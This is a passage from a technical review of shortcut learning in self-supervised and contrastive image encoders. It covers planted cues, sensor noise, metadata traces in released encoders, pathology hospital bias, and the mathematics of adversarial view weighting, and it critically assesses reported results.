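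Most of these fixes also destroy useful information, such as colour. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposed a less destructive fix, which splits the image into one lightness channel and two colour channels and blurs only the colour. This hides the tiny shifts between colours but keeps large areas of colour and all the fine detail in lightness.

Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, tested three of the jigsaw fixes separately. They used an easier, four-tile puzzle on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and then trained a classifier starting from the pretrained weights. Randomly shifting the tiles improved the classifier's accuracy the most, greyscale images helped slightly, and normalising the tiles made no difference. Using all three fixes gave lower accuracy than the shifts alone on both the puzzle and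 classification, so the combination had made the puzzle harder without improving the features.

STL-10 photographs are only 96 pixels wide, and shrinking a photograph that far probably removes most of its colour fringes. Greyscale may therefore matter more for larger images. Keshav and Delattre also found that increasing the shifts gradually during pretraining led to better classification than keeping them fixed. They suggest that the network first learns the content of the tiles along with the shortcut, and relies more on the content as the shortcut weakens.

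### Planting a cue that identifies the input

Chen, Luo and Li planted a shortcut whose strength they could vary, which is hard to do with a shortcut found by accident. They added extra channels to images, each filled with a single random bit, and applied SimCLR's augmentations only to the ordinary channels, so both views of an image carried the same bits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few bits stopped learning completely. The damage also appeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and neither a different contrastive loss nor a larger batch prevented it.

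A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image from its representation, suffered much less, as the masked autoencoder did in the watermark test.

Ordinary photographs don't have a channel of identical bits, so Chen, Luo and Li also tested more natural competing features. They overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs and, in another test, placed digits of different sizes in one image. Features that were easier to learn suppressed the others, and large objects suppressed small ones.

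Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, combined each three-channel CIFAR-10 photograph with an unrelated handwritten digit in a fourth channel. A probe on SimCLR's representations identified the digit with 99% accuracy and the subject of the photograph with 10%, which is chance for ten classes. For MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that stores negatives from earlier batches, accuracy was 98% on the digit and 77% on the photograph.

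With the random bits, by contrast, Chen, Luo and Li found that storing negatives in the same way did not help. SimCLR's accuracy on the subject also varied with the contrastive temperature, from 29% at 0.1 to 10% at 0.25 and 0.5. How badly a feature suffers therefore depends on the training settings as well as the competing cue, so a single result for "contrastive learning" can mislead.

The views can also be an image and its caption. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) adds the same unique identifier to both, so a model can match the pair without using the scene or the words that describe it. Contrastive models trained on such pairs learned mainly the identifier. Ordinary captions may provide a similar cue, for example when they repeat text printed on the image.

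To test whether a different objective would avoid the problem, Wang and colleagues added a visual identifier of this kind, a corner patch, to every image. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the patch reduced SimCLR's probe accuracy from 31.13% to 0.50%, again exactly chance.

Their zero-flow encoder has to represent everything in one view that helps to predict the other. During training, a second network learns a flow that carries samples between two distributions of the first view, one given the whole second view and one given only its representation. The encoder learns to bring this flow to zero at its midpoint, which happens only if the two distributions are the same. A representation of the patch alone would fail, because the rest of the second view still helps to predict the first.

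The next table gives linear probe accuracy without and with the patch.

| Method | STL-10, clean | STL-10, patch | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.23% | 10.00% | 15.28% | 0.10% |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.80% | 52.21% | 6.19% | 7.01% |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.49% | 56.14% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder had the same small architecture, which makes their comparison fair. Images reconstructed from the zero-flow representations showed both the patch and the rest of the picture, so the encoder had learned the shortcut and still kept other information about the image.

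On clean images, however, SimCLR was about 20 points better on STL-10 and more than twice as accurate on ImageNet, so it is the better choice for developers whose images contain no such patch. Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to beat SimCLR in its usual setting.

### When the soundtrack is enough

A whole modality can be a shortcut. In *LeavJEPA*, Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder on short video clips with sound. The encoder accepts sound, images or both. Its loss has an alignment term and an anti-collapse term, and uses no negatives. Two main views of each clip contain both modalities, and the alignment term pulls every view's vector towards the average of these two views' vectors.

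The main views are eight-second windows from a ten-second clip, so they share at least six seconds of unaltered soundtrack. An encoder can therefore match them very well by sound alone. Robson and colleagues tested whether this happens by changing only the additional views and keeping the encoder, loss and training budget the same. They trained on VGGSound, which has 309 classes of clips, so guessing would give about 0.3% accuracy. The attentive probe in the table is a stronger classifier that can also use the encoder's outputs for individual pieces of sound and image.

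| Additional views | Alignment loss | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with sound only, one with images only | 0.042 | 43.9% | 47.1% |
| Both modalities, each dropped at random | 0.060 | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Both modalities, partly masked | 0.018 | 23.1% | 34.1% |
| Both modalities | 0.004 | 13.7% | 24.7% |
| None | 0.003 | 10.3% | 23.2% |
| Pretraining on sound alone, for comparison | 0.005 | 14.1% | 22.5% |

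When every view contained both sound and images, the encoder had almost no alignment loss, yet its linear probe was no more accurate than after pretraining on sound alone. The encoder had not collapsed, since the standard deviation of its outputs was 0.984, close to the target of 1. Giving it one view with only sound and one with only images more than tripled the probe's accuracy, although the alignment loss was ten times as high.

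Part of this gain could come from a harder task, since masking both modalities also helped. But difficulty cannot explain all of it, because random dropping produced the highest alignment loss and a lower accuracy than the fixed single-modality views.

The evidence that the encoder ignored the images is indirect, since it rests on the similar scores of the encoder trained on both modalities and the one trained on sound alone. A low probe score can also have other causes. When Robson and colleagues doubled the weight of the anti-collapse term, the linear probe again stayed near 13%, but this time the alignment loss was stuck at about 0.33 because the encoder had failed to match the views at all. A more direct test would be to silence the clips and measure how much accuracy the encoder trained on joint views retains.

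Most of the results, including all those in the table, come from single runs. The difference between 13.7% and 14.1% is therefore not meaningful, but a gap of 30 points is very unlikely to be chance. The benefit also carried over to other data. After pretraining on about two million clips from AudioSet, the larger version of the model scored 31.56 out of 100 on a sound classification benchmark with sound alone, 18.25 with images alone and 36.03 with both. It could evidently use both modalities, although the best competing method scored 42.90.

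An adversary that only reweighted joint views could not have produced this gain, because they all contain the soundtrack, and views without it have to be created before they can be reweighted.

### Fresh noise for each view

Sensor noise is harder to remove than a soundtrack because it is mixed into every pixel. Patil and Wang estimated the clean picture and added different noise to each view, as the noise-alignment threshold requires. They first tested whether this made representations less sensitive to noise. For every clean CIFAR-10 test image they made eight noisy copies and computed

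$$\nu = \frac{S_W}{S_W + S_B}$$

Here $S_W$ is the average squared distance from each noisy copy's vector to the mean vector of that image's eight copies. $S_B$ is the average squared distance from these image means to the mean over all images. If $\nu$ is zero, changing the noise does not change the representation.

With ordinary views, $\nu$ ranged from 0.020 for weak speckle noise to 0.115 for strong Gaussian noise, averaged over three pretraining methods. Fresh noise reduced $\nu$ under all six noise conditions, by 23.3% to 45.1%. Even when $\nu$ was highest, most of the variation between representations came from differences between images. Those differences could be as crude as average brightness, so the representations were not necessarily good. A high $\nu$ also does not prove that an encoder used noise to match views, because noise can disturb an encoder that never did so.

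A comparison on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence that shared noise causes the problem. Patil and Wang tested three pretraining methods under six noise conditions and averaged the probe accuracy on clean test images over the 18 combinations:

| How the training views were made | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary views of the noisy image | 42.68% |
| Denoised image | 46.35% |
| Denoised image, with fresh noise of the exact type in each view | 53.24% |
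| Patil and Wang's method | 57.68% |
| True clean image, with fresh noise of the exact type in each view | 59.37% |

Putting noise back into the denoised images improved accuracy by almost 7 points. A shortcut explains this well, because a denoiser leaves errors that carry over into both views, and fresh noise can hide them. If noise were a problem only because it obscures the picture, adding it back should have lowered accuracy. Fresh noise does not make up for every poor estimate of the clean image, however. The gain fell to 2.2 points with a second denoiser, and under strong speckle noise, adding noise lowered the accuracy of all three methods.

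Patil and Wang then used real microscope images of single cells, adding no noise of their own. The dataset has 32,266 images in seven stages of the cell cycle. They also switched off each part of their method in turn. The table shows probe accuracy, averaged over three runs. BYOL uses no negatives, and its encoder learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

| Method | Ordinary views | Noise removed only | Fresh noise, no learned transformation | Full method |
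|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 46.9% | 47.3% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| VICReg | 46.8% | 46.1% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| LeJEPA | 47.5% | 47.6% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.5% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| BYOL | 63.4% | 59.6% | 46.5% | 75.7% |

SimCLR gained 28.6 points, 27.3 of them from fresh noise without the learned transformation. The transformation, which evens out the noise across brightness levels, added little more than a point for SimCLR, VICReg and LeJEPA. These first three rows do not support Patil and Wang's description of both parts as essential.

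The transformation appears to matter far more for MoCo-v2 and BYOL, though the comparison may overstate this. Patil and Wang used the same noise setting, 0.8, with and without the transformation. Because the transformation changes the scale of the pixel values, the same setting may add a different amount of noise relative to the picture. BYOL also fell to 46.0% with the full method when they raised the setting to 1.5, so too much noise could explain BYOL's failure without the transformation.

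In that experiment, BYOL, SimCLR and VICReg stayed near their original accuracy at settings below 0.2, and all three improved greatly at settings between 0.4 and 1.0. This is roughly what we would expect from a noise-alignment threshold, although each setting was run only once.

The gains were much smaller on pregnancy ultrasound scans. SimCLR's score rose from 65.57 to 71.01 out of 100, and MoCo-v2's from 69.11 to 69.24. This may be partly because ultrasound speckle is usually correlated between neighbouring pixels, which the method does not account for.

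The ultrasound test set also included 1,071 images from a machine that had supplied only 11 of the 7,129 training images. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 52.26% to 59.23% on this machine and from 76.44% to 79.50% on two common ones. The larger gain on the unfamiliar machine fits the shortcut explanation, because an encoder that relies on the noise of familiar machines should do badly on a new one.

### Training a second encoder on what the first missed

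Most of the remedies so far require knowing what the shortcut is, or at least its general kind. The zero-flow objective does not, and neither does a method by Zhang and colleagues, which also has no adversary. They train an encoder with standard InfoNCE and group the images by the similarity of their representations. They then train a new encoder using only negatives from the anchor's own group. If the first encoder learned colour, images in one group have similar colours, so colour no longer identifies the positive and the new encoder has to use something else.

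Zhang and colleagues regroup the images after each stage, and in the next stage they draw an anchor's negatives only from images that shared its group in every earlier stage. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 implies that the new encoder will tend to drop whatever those images have in common, so Zhang and colleagues keep all the encoders and concatenate their representations.

They compared this with ordinary SimCLR and with Feature Dropout, which adversarially alters the images to break the features an encoder already uses. The table gives linear probe accuracy. The shape, texture and colour tasks use synthetic images, and the last row uses photographs of celebrities.

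| Feature | SimCLR | Feature Dropout | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of photograph, with competing digit | 29% | 78% | 87% |
| Competing digit | 98% | 86% | 99% |
| Shape | 81% | 75% | 100% |
| Texture | 99% | 73% | 100% |
| Colour | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Smiling | 75% | 89% | 79% |

The adversary recovered most of the information about the photograph but lost some about the digit, and on the synthetic images it made all three features worse. Staged training kept what SimCLR had already learned, as expected, since it keeps the first encoder, but it was worse than the adversary at detecting smiles.

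The comparison favors staged training, which used three encoders and three times as many training epochs as SimCLR. But extra capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split the images into only two groups after each stage. The encoders ignored the photograph through stage 4, then abruptly switched to it at stage 5. Separating ten digits takes at least four two-way splits, because three give only eight groups. The switch therefore came at about the time when negatives could start to share the anchor's digit.

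Each split leaves fewer possible negatives, which limits the number of stages. With $K$ groups per stage, $N$ rounds of grouping, $M$ images and batches of size $b$, Zhang and colleagues require

$$K^{N} \le \frac{M}{b}$$

so that an average group can fill a batch. They reached this limit when they applied the method to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They had about 12 million images and batches of 8,192, which allows roughly 1,465 groups. Three rounds with ten groups each make 1,000, and a fourth would make 10,000.

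The resulting model matched 32.6% of the image pairs in a benchmark called MMVP to the right descriptions, compared with 20.0% for the original CLIP. The benchmark is small, with 15 pairs for each of nine visual attributes, so the gain is 17 pairs out of 135. On orientation, the number of correctly matched pairs fell from four to one. MMVP also consists of selected pairs that CLIP represents as nearly identical, which puts the original model at a disadvantage against almost any model that differs from it.

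### From planted cues to ordinary data

Planting a shortcut gives good evidence of cause because nothing else changes. When Wang and colleagues added a random patch that carried no information about the class, SimCLR's performance fell to chance. This shows that an encoder will fail to learn features it would otherwise have learned if an easier cue identifies the input. The experiments with random bits show that the amount of shared information also matters, and those with competing digits show that the cue can be a meaningful object.

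Such experiments cannot show how common these shortcuts are, partly because the researchers protect the cue from augmentation. Chen, Luo and Li did not augment their extra channels, but they point out that developers normally rely on augmentation to remove easy, uninformative features. Augmentation would often crop out or distort a natural cue in one of the views. Such a cue would also rarely be unique to each image, and it might be correlated with the subject, as grass is with cows.

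Removing a shortcut from ordinary data gives a better estimate of how much it hurts performance on that data, but with less certainty that the shortcut is the cause, because the removal changes other things too. Fresh noise hides both the original noise and fine texture, and dropping the soundtrack makes the whole task harder. The benefit also varies widely. Fresh noise improved SimCLR by 28.6 points on cell images and about 5 on ultrasound scans. Staged training added 58 points where a digit competed with the photograph, but only a little over two for MoCo-v2 on ordinary STL-10 photographs.

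The small gain on STL-10 suggests that severe suppression is less common in ordinary photographs, but one dataset and one remedy are not enough to establish this, since the remedy may have failed to remove a shortcut. To estimate how common shortcuts are, researchers also have to check encoders trained on unmodified data for information they should not encode, such as which camera took the picture.

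## Audits of trained encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 released image encoders for traces of *metadata*, meaning facts about how a camera took a picture and how software processed it afterwards. Some encoders had learned to predict ImageNet labels, and vision-language encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match images with captions. Ramos and colleagues call only DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 "self-supervised", which learned from images alone, although matching captions is also a contrastive task.

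### What a probe can read

One audit recompressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings, then trained a linear probe to predict the setting from the frozen representation. Most of these differences are hard to see. JPEG quality, for example, varied only between 75 and 95. Yet with some vision-language encoders, the probe picked the right JPEG setting out of six more than 80% of the time, and it did as well on the three sharpening and three resizing settings. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised encoders.

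Camera information is harder to test for because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a probe could guess the camera from the subject. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues used Flickr photographs with recorded camera details and hid the central 95% of each image, leaving a frame about three pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. They also trained and tested the probe on photographs by different people. The probe still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy for every vision-language encoder and over 30% for a few, compared with 11% by chance. No self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%.

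### Readable does not mean relied on

A probe is trained to find any direction in the representation that predicts the camera, so it can amplify a very faint one. A classifier that recognises dogs from the same representation may give that direction no weight.

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, used InfoNCE to train an ImageNet encoder further on X-rays from two hospitals. A probe distinguished the hospitals with 98.9% accuracy, yet the encoder detected pneumonia in a third dataset better than the original ImageNet encoder did, with an AUC of 0.780 compared with 0.674 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

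They then added an adversary trained to predict the hospital, and trained the encoder to defeat it. This cut the probe's accuracy to 85.0%, but the average AUC fell to 0.724 and varied widely between the three runs. Three runs are too few to show that the adversary did harm, but they provide no evidence that making the hospital harder to predict improved the diagnosis. The hospital was also a weak shortcut in this pretext task, because half of each batch came from each hospital. Knowing the hospital therefore ruled out only about half of the negatives and could lower the loss by roughly 0.7 nats at most.

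To find out whether predictions depend on metadata, one has to change the metadata and see whether the predictions change. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images, and varied how they processed those neighbours. Suppose the test image is a dog saved at JPEG quality 75. In the *pos-same* arrangement, the other dogs also have quality 75 and everything else has quality 95. In *neg-same*, the other dogs have quality 95 and everything else has 75. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, call the probe's accuracy *metadata prediction* and define *semantic prediction distraction* as the gap in accuracy between the two arrangements:

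$$\Delta_p = \lvert A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}} \rvert$$

Both arrangements use the same photographs, so an encoder that did not rely on compression would have a gap of zero, however well a probe could detect the compression.

In a simple model, a difference in subject adds $s$ to the squared distance between two representations, and a difference in metadata adds $m$.

| Processing of the training images | Distance to the same subject | Distance to another subject |
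|---|---|---|
| All like the test image | $0$ | $s$ |
| All unlike the test image | $m$ | $s + m$ |
| Pos-same | $0$ | $s + m$ |
| Neg-same | $m$ | $s$ |

The nearest neighbour has the wrong subject only under neg-same, and only if $m > s$. The second row resembles an ordinary robustness test, in which all the test images are altered. There, every distance grows by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. This would explain why Ramos and colleagues found near-normal accuracy in that arrangement even for encoders that did badly under neg-same.

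JPEG compression interfered with the encoders most, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, self-supervised encoders were the least sensitive, and some supervised encoders, mainly ConvNeXt models, were in between.

To test the effect of camera type, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among distractors taken with either the same type of camera as the given photograph or the other type. Distraction here is the difference between these two conditions in how often the matching photograph ranked first. All the encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera, and one fell from almost perfect retrieval to below 85%.

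Neg-same is an extreme arrangement that few real collections resemble. The test also relies on distances, whereas a classifier trained on varied images could learn to ignore the metadata direction. Distraction therefore shows that metadata can change a prediction, but not how many errors metadata causes in ordinary use.

### Labels and captions as the source

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the labels and captions used in pretraining. If photographs of one subject tend to come from similar cameras or websites, metadata help to predict the label, so training on labels can encourage an encoder to represent them. They measured the association between metadata and labels with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 if one determines the other. V between JPEG settings and class was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k.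 Uncorrected V would be roughly 0.03 and 0.04 for datasets of these sizes even if the categories were unrelated, so these correlations are very weak.

Correlations between image content and camera metadata were stronger in LAION, a collection of captioned web images. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In a random sample of 6.4 million images, Cramér's V between the topic and the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO speed was 0.255.

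Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k, as this account predicts. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also ran controlled experiments. They randomly assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings, and trained encoders from scratch.

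As the share rose, the probe predicted the JPEG setting more accurately and distraction increased. At high shares, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images recompressed by the same rule, so the encoder was using compression to predict the class. Traces of resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also became easier to detect, although only compression had been tied to the classes. The encoders seem to have become sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general.

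The experiment with captions gave a similar result. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders with CLIP's loss on three LAION subsets of equal size, whose V values were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The subset with the strongest correlation consistently produced more distraction, and the one with the weakest tended to produce less. Probe accuracy followed no clear pattern, which is another reason not to use it as a measure of reliance.

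These experiments support the audit's explanation for labels and captions, but they do not show that matching two views of an image has the same effect. DINOv2 is among the least sensitive encoders in the audit, which is evidence against any general claim that self-supervision makes shortcuts worse. Stojnić and colleagues note that DINO and DINOv2 are still somewhat sensitive, because metadata can help to match views of the same image. Metadata is a weak cue for this, however, because even 22 equally common JPEG settings carry only about 4.5 bits, so many negatives have the same setting as the image being matched.

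### Colour jitter, blur and greyscale

A second explanation for DINOv2's low sensitivity is that its training randomly changes colours, blurs images and converts some to greyscale, which disturbs the pixel patterns that metadata leave behind. CLIP's training has no such heavy augmentation. Stojnić and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the three augmentations to the training of a supervised ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet-1k. They also tested an adversary that acts after training. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

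| Treatment | JPEG setting read by probe | Manufacturer read by probe | Subject accuracy | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default training | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Colour jitter, blur and greyscale | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversary after training | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

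The augmentations roughly halved all three kinds of distraction and lowered accuracy by about one point. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to the camera. The probe could still identify the JPEG setting at a rate far above the 17% chance level, so the augmentations had reduced the encoder's reliance on compression more than the probe's ability to detect it.

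Accuracy on sketches also rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. This may be partly because an encoder trained on greyscale images relies less on colour, so the increase is not clear evidence that metadata had been the problem.

Ramos and colleagues had earlier retrained CLIP with similar augmentations on about 15 million captioned images. Traces of processing became much weaker, and traces of the camera somewhat weaker. SigLIP does not fit this explanation well, because it encodes less about JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders trained without heavy augmentation. Neither team retrained a self-supervised encoder without its augmentations, so it is unclear how much of DINOv2's advantage comes from augmentation and how much from training without labels.

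The adversary in the table adds one linear layer, initialized to the identity, after the frozen encoder. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. The classifier is then frozen, and the layer learns to make the classifier's predictions as close to uniform as possible. Other terms in the loss keep the output close to the original representation and push apart images that share a setting. Training alternates between the classifier and the layer ten times.

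When applied to released encoders, an adversary trained with metadata labels reduced sensitivity to other metadata as well as to compression. It often improved accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images, with the largest gains for the most sensitive encoders, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse. The labels identify which feature to remove, whereas an adversary that only raises the pretraining loss has no such guidance. Because this method is applied after pretraining, it cannot recover a useful feature that the encoder never learned.

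### Hospitals in pathology slides

Heavy augmentation does not protect encoders of microscope slides nearly as well. Most of these encoders learn from images alone, often with DINOv2's method. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) found strong traces of the hospital in all ten pathology encoders it tested. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a probe could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy from nine of the ten.

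De Jong and colleagues also introduced a robustness index, which *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) computes from each sample's 25 nearest neighbours. It divides the number of neighbours with the same biological class by the number from the same hospital. Only the encoder Virchow2 scored above 1. That threshold is only a rough guide, since a random representation would also exceed it if the data had more hospitals than classes.

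Classification errors are better evidence of reliance on the source hospital. When classifiers built on these encoders mistook one cancer type for another, de Jong and colleagues could attribute the mistakes to images of other classes from the same hospital, which is the neg-same arrangement in real data.

In pathology, a probe's high accuracy at predicting the hospital can also be misleading. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, stands for one institution and one cancer type. A probe could therefore narrow down the code by recognising the cancer. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) raises a related problem in radiology, warning against treating labels derived from metadata as true hospital labels.

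Later benchmarks confirm the general finding. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. None of the 20 encoders its developers tested was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also compares 20 encoders and finds very similar rankings on three benchmarks, so the sensitivity seems to be a stable property of each encoder.

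One remedy, used in *Contrastive fine-tuning*, is to fine-tune an encoder without labels on matched images of the same tissue with different stains and scanners. The encoder can then no longer use the scanner to match the views, and robustness improved in that paper. The noise-alignment threshold suggests the same remedy because it requires views that differ in the irrelevant feature.

### Self-supervised and supervised encoders compared

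The released encoders differ in data, design and augmentation, so comparisons between them reveal little about the effect of the training objective. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, held more of these factors constant. They trained two networks of the same design on chest X-rays with the same augmentations, one on diagnostic labels and the other by matching X-rays with radiology reports. Symbols planted in the training images usually indicated the diagnosis. After fine-tuning both networks on clean X-rays, they tested them on images where the symbols appeared only on patients *without* the diagnosis. The supervised network had an AUC of 0.012, which means it followed the symbols almost without exception, while the image-text network had an AUC of 0.648.

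Palepu and Beam suggest that a report contains much more than a yes-or-no label, so a symbol explains less of it. But the image-text network had also learned the shortcut. Before fine-tuning, its AUC on the misleading images was only 0.165. Part of the gap may arise because fine-tuning gave it a new classification layer, whereas the supervised network kept the one it had trained on the symbols. When the training data had no symbols, the image-text network performed worse on clean X-rays, with an AUC of 0.812 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.867 for the supervised network.

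In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared supervised encoders with encoders trained on images alone. In each of their five datasets, an irrelevant attribute is correlated with the class, as a water background is with water birds. They trained a linear probe on balanced data and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and attribute the probe handles worst. SimSiam, listed in the table, matches views of an image without using negative examples.

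| Dataset | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Supervised, average | Supervised, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 81.9% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit, colour) | 82.1% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 55.8% | 42.3% | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 (object, line colour) | 75.1% | 43.4% | 89.9% | 79.6% |
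| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | 50.7% | 48.3% | 67.9% | 41.1% |

The supervised encoder had the better worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets, but it had been trained on the test task's labels. SimSiam's average accuracies on MetaShift and Waterbirds are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so it had barely learned those tasks. SimSiam's accuracy dropped more from average to worst group than the supervised encoder's on MetaShift and Spurious CIFAR-10, and less on the other three datasets. These results are weak evidence that self-supervised encoders rely more on shortcuts.

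The difference mostly disappeared when Hamidieh and colleagues used encoders pretrained on ImageNet. SimCLR's worst-group accuracy was 87.2% on CelebA, compared with 79.4% for the supervised encoder, and 78.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.3%. The two were practically equal on Coloured MNIST, and SimCLR was 3.4 points behind on MetaShift.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tried to fix the small encoders by resampling the pretraining data, which is more relevant to reweighting. Giving every group the same number of images raised worst-group accuracy by up to 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 14.4 to 19.4 points on Spurious CIFAR-10. They blame the augmentations. On Waterbirds, a classifier confused augmented images of different bird types on the same background 25.3% of the time, but images of the same type on different backgrounds 11.2% of the time. Augmentation thus made bird types harder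 to tell apart than backgrounds, and balancing the groups does not change that.

Hamidieh and colleagues had more success altering the views inside the network, by removing small weights from the last layers of the encoder that processes one of the two views. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds. The reported gain on MetaShift, from 42.3% to 79.6%, is doubtful, because the method's reported average accuracy is only 70.1%, and worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the average. All five datasets are small for pretraining, and the researchers could not run the same test on larger ones, which lack labels for the irrelevant attributes.

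## The mathematics of adversarial view weights

Hamidieh and colleagues balanced their groups by resampling, which fixed the proportions before training began. An adversary that weights views sets the proportions during training instead, based on the encoder's current loss on each view. That loss is a single number per view and the only information the adversary uses, and most of the method's strengths and weaknesses come from relying on it alone.

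### The min-max objective

Suppose there are $V$ views, or pairs of views, and an encoder with parameters $\theta$ has loss $L_v(\theta)$ on view $v$. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_V$ are non-negative and sum to one. The encoder minimises the weighted loss while the adversary maximises it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{v=1}^{V} w_v L_v(\theta)$$

This *min-max objective* is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case over a set of allowed reweightings of the data. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, surveys several uses of DRO that differ mainly in this set. Here, the set consists of all weightings of the $V$ views.

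For a fixed encoder, the losses are constants, so the weighted loss is linear in the weights. Moving weight $\delta$ from view $a$ to view $b$ changes the weighted loss by $\delta(L_b - L_a)$, which is positive whenever $b$ has the higher loss. The adversary therefore maximizes the weighted loss by putting all the weight on the view with the highest loss, and the objective reduces to $\min_\theta \max_v L_v(\theta)$.

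Suppose an encoder is trained on watermarked photographs, with three ways of making a pair of views. In the *shortcut* pair, both views show the watermark, and the loss is 0.2. The *useful* pair leaves the watermark out, so the encoder has to recognise the subject, and the loss is 1.0. The *noisy* pair is so corrupted that little is left to match, and the loss is 2.3. The adversary puts all the weight on the noisy pair because it has the highest loss. If the encoder cannot reduce that loss much, the weight stays there and the other two pairs stop influencing training, which is called *weight collapse*.

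Training need not end with all the weight on one view, even though the adversary's best response always puts it there. As the encoder improves on the hardest view, it may get worse on another, which then becomes the hardest. Training can settle at a *saddle point*, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve its objective by changing alone. For example, let the encoder have a single parameter, with $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $\theta = 2/3$, where both equal 4/9. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, $\theta = 2/3$ also minimises the weighted loss, so changing $\theta$ cannot lower it. Changing the weights cannot raise it either, because the two losses are equal. The first view has twice the weight of the second because the second loss is twice as steep at that point and the weighted gradients must cancel.

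At a saddle point, all views with positive weight have the same loss, and no other view has a higher one. The weight can therefore be spread over several views only if the encoder makes their losses equal and no other view's loss is higher. If the noisy pair's loss never falls below 2.25 and the other two pairs' losses stay well under that, all the weight goes to the noisy pair. Any encoder that reaches 2.25 on the noisy pair is then optimal, even if its loss on the useful pair is 2.0. A better optimiser would not prevent this collapse, because the objective causes it.

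One approach is to find mixed weights in one run and reuse them as fixed weights in another. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proposes a version of this, in which a single new model is trained on the hardest mixture of data sources, taken from the saddle point of a simplified game. A result for convex losses supports the approach. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove that, for such losses, some fixed weighting has the worst-case solution among its minimisers. They also give a non-convex counterexample with two data points, where the worst-case solution has a maximum loss of 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a maximum loss of 1.0. The guarantee does not cover deep encoders, because their losses are non-convex.

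### Methods that favour the easiest view

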